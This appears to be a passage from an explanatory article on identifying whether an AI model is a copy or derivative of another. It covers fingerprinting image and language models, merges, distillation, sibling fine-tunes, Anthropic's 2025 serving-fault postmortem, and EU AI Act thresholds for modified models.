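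The decoder caused some of these failures. SD1.5 first produces a compressed version of the picture, which the decoder turns into pixels. When the researchers gave SD1.5 the decoder from SD2.1, the software attributed all 24 sets of images to SD2.1. Openjourney, a style fine-tune of SD1.5, has a different decoder from its base. When they gave it SD1.5's decoder, the software attributed all of its sets to SD1.5. A copier could therefore defeat this fingerprint by swapping only the decoder.

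The result also depends on what the fingerprint measures. With the forensic program, the base model accounted for 61% of the variation among the four fine-tunes and the style for 24%. With CLIP, a program that represents what a picture shows, the style accounted for 57% and the base for 24%. By that measure, two anime models built on different bases were closer to each other than to their own base models.

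### Copies with several ancestors

Merging raises a different problem, because more than one model may be a correct answer. Chen and colleagues merged SD1.5 with DreamShaper-8 in known proportions and measured where each merge's fingerprint fell on the line between its parents:

t = (q − u) · (v − u) / |v − u|²

Here u, v and q are the fingerprints of SD1.5, DreamShaper-8 and the merge, and t is 0 at SD1.5's position and 1 at DreamShaper-8's. Merges with 25%, 50% and 75% of DreamShaper-8 had t values of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.47. These are in the right order, but an investigator who took t as a proportion would conclude that DreamShaper-8 made up 29% of an even merge. An even merge of two FLUX.1 models had a t value of 0.20.

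These merges also show why a shared ancestor confuses the question. DreamShaper-8 is a fine-tune of SD1.5, so its weights are W + Δ, where W stands for SD1.5's weights. An even merge of the two is

½W + ½(W + Δ) = W + ½Δ

This is the same as SD1.5 with half of DreamShaper-8's changes. An investigator who didn't know about DreamShaper-8 would see only a mild fine-tune of SD1.5.

Language models pose the same difficulty. In Tang and colleagues' tests, TrFP linked the merged model, EvoLLM-JP-7B, about equally to each of its three parents. Those links are correct, but all three parents are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, so another Mistral fine-tune that contributed nothing to the merge might score about as well.

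An investigator who has the weights of a merged model and all its parents can often recover the proportions in which the parents were combined, because a simple merge gives billions of equations with only a few unknowns. The investigator has to know which models to include, and the estimate becomes less accurate if the maker has trained the merged model further.

Distillation can give a model another ancestor whose weights it does not inherit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model. In *Who Built This Model?*, the Trace measure correctly links the distilled model to the Qwen model. Only the distilled model's behaviour or DeepSeek's documentation could reveal R1's role.

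### Siblings that look alike

An investigator may know which model family a copy comes from but still need to know which member of it was copied. For example, a company might want to know whether a rival copied the company's fine-tune of Llama or fine-tuned Llama itself.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,951 community image generators, many of them fine-tunes of the same few bases. They registered some of the generators and measured how well the software could tell from eight images whether they came from a registered generator. The AUC was 0.70 with 16 registered generators, 0.63 with 128 and 0.57 with 1,024. At 1,024, the standard methods they used for comparison did little or no better than guessing. The software recognised families much more easily, picking the right one 87% of the time among 495 community fine-tunes with a documented base.

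Part of the decline occurs because each additional registered sibling is another chance for a false match. If each registered sibling had an independent 1% chance of matching an unregistered fine-tune, the chance of at least one false match would be about 15% with 16 siblings and almost 100% with 1,024.

Models fine-tuned from the same base can be less similar to each other than models trained separately on the same data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared language models by the tokens to which they assign high probability. Fine-tunes of a common base had an average similarity of 0.39, while separately trained models with identical data averaged 0.48. Correcting for differences in vocabulary almost closed the gap, with averages of 0.33 and 0.35. The measure also barely separated compressed copies from different models. A 4-bit copy had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with its original,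 while the most similar pair of different models scored 0.81.

Telling siblings apart requires evidence from after they separated, such as a mark that the fine-tune's maker planted. The training-order test could also work, since it applies to any stage of training in which the developer shuffled the data. But fine-tuning sets are small, and the maker can't test more examples than the set contains. With 10,000 examples, the correlation would have to be at least 0.056 to give a p-value of 10⁻⁸.

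### When the original changes

All these comparisons require a fixed original. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep an exact copy, although its label may be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, was apparently trained on a different dataset from the one documented, so an investigator who trusted the label would have used the wrong reference. Testing the model against the documented training order gave a p-value of 0.91, while testing it against the other dataset's order gave 10⁻⁶⁰.

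With a closed model, the reference is whatever the developer's service returns on the day. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained how faults in its serving systems had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour.
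- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, which sometimes made the system drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected two other models.

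Anthropic attributes the poor answers to these faults alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand. Users could not tell from the model's name that anything had changed. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

An outside audit could easily have blamed the wrong company. Requests sent through Amazon's Bedrock service were much less likely to go to the wrong server (0.18% at the peak), and the nonsensical characters didn't appear there. If an auditor had collected reference answers from Anthropic on 31 August and compared them with answers from Bedrock, any difference would have made Amazon's service look like the altered copy, even though Anthropic's was the faulty one.

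The timing and the choice of account would also have mattered. At a rate of 0.8%, an audit of 80 independent queries would have had a 47% chance of including at least one misrouted request. At 16%, it would have included about 13. But the requests weren't independent. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one auditor might have seen many bad answers while another saw none.

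The repairs also changed the reference. Anthropic replaced an approximate method of selecting likely tokens with an exact one, and warned that tokens near the cut-off might differ slightly. Answers an auditor stored in July would therefore not perfectly match those from the healthy service in October. Auditors can reduce this problem by collecting answers from the original and the suspect at the same time, and repeating this on several days. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders have only stored answers to compare against.

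### When a copy stops being a copy

A copy's file stops being identical to the original as soon as anyone changes a single weight. Whether the two models behave alike depends on the tasks and on how much difference the user will accept. A 4-bit conversion may still pass a test of behavior after its file has changed completely, while the faulty Claude service could fail one with nothing wrong in the model itself.

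Descent has no such end point. Further training can remove the evidence that CodeLlama came from Llama 2, but it can't change that fact. The training-order test missed some Pythia fine-tunes, including fin-pythia-1.4b, a known derivative with a p-value of 0.64.

The law may draw the line elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Cursor says its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the Kimi base, which is far above that threshold, but Composer 2 still descends from Kimi.

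Whether a changed model counts as new also depends on who changed it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, says that later development by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. On this reading, CodeLlama, which Meta made from its own Llama 2, would count as the same model despite its very different behaviour.

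A threshold applied separately to each modification can also miss gradual change. If 20 companies modified a model one after another, each adding training worth 5% of the original's compute, none would cross the one-third threshold, but together they would have used as much compute as the original did.

A security team may not need to establish a copy's origin. If the original model has a known flaw, the team can test the copy for it directly. A distant descendant that still has the flaw needs the same repair as an exact copy.
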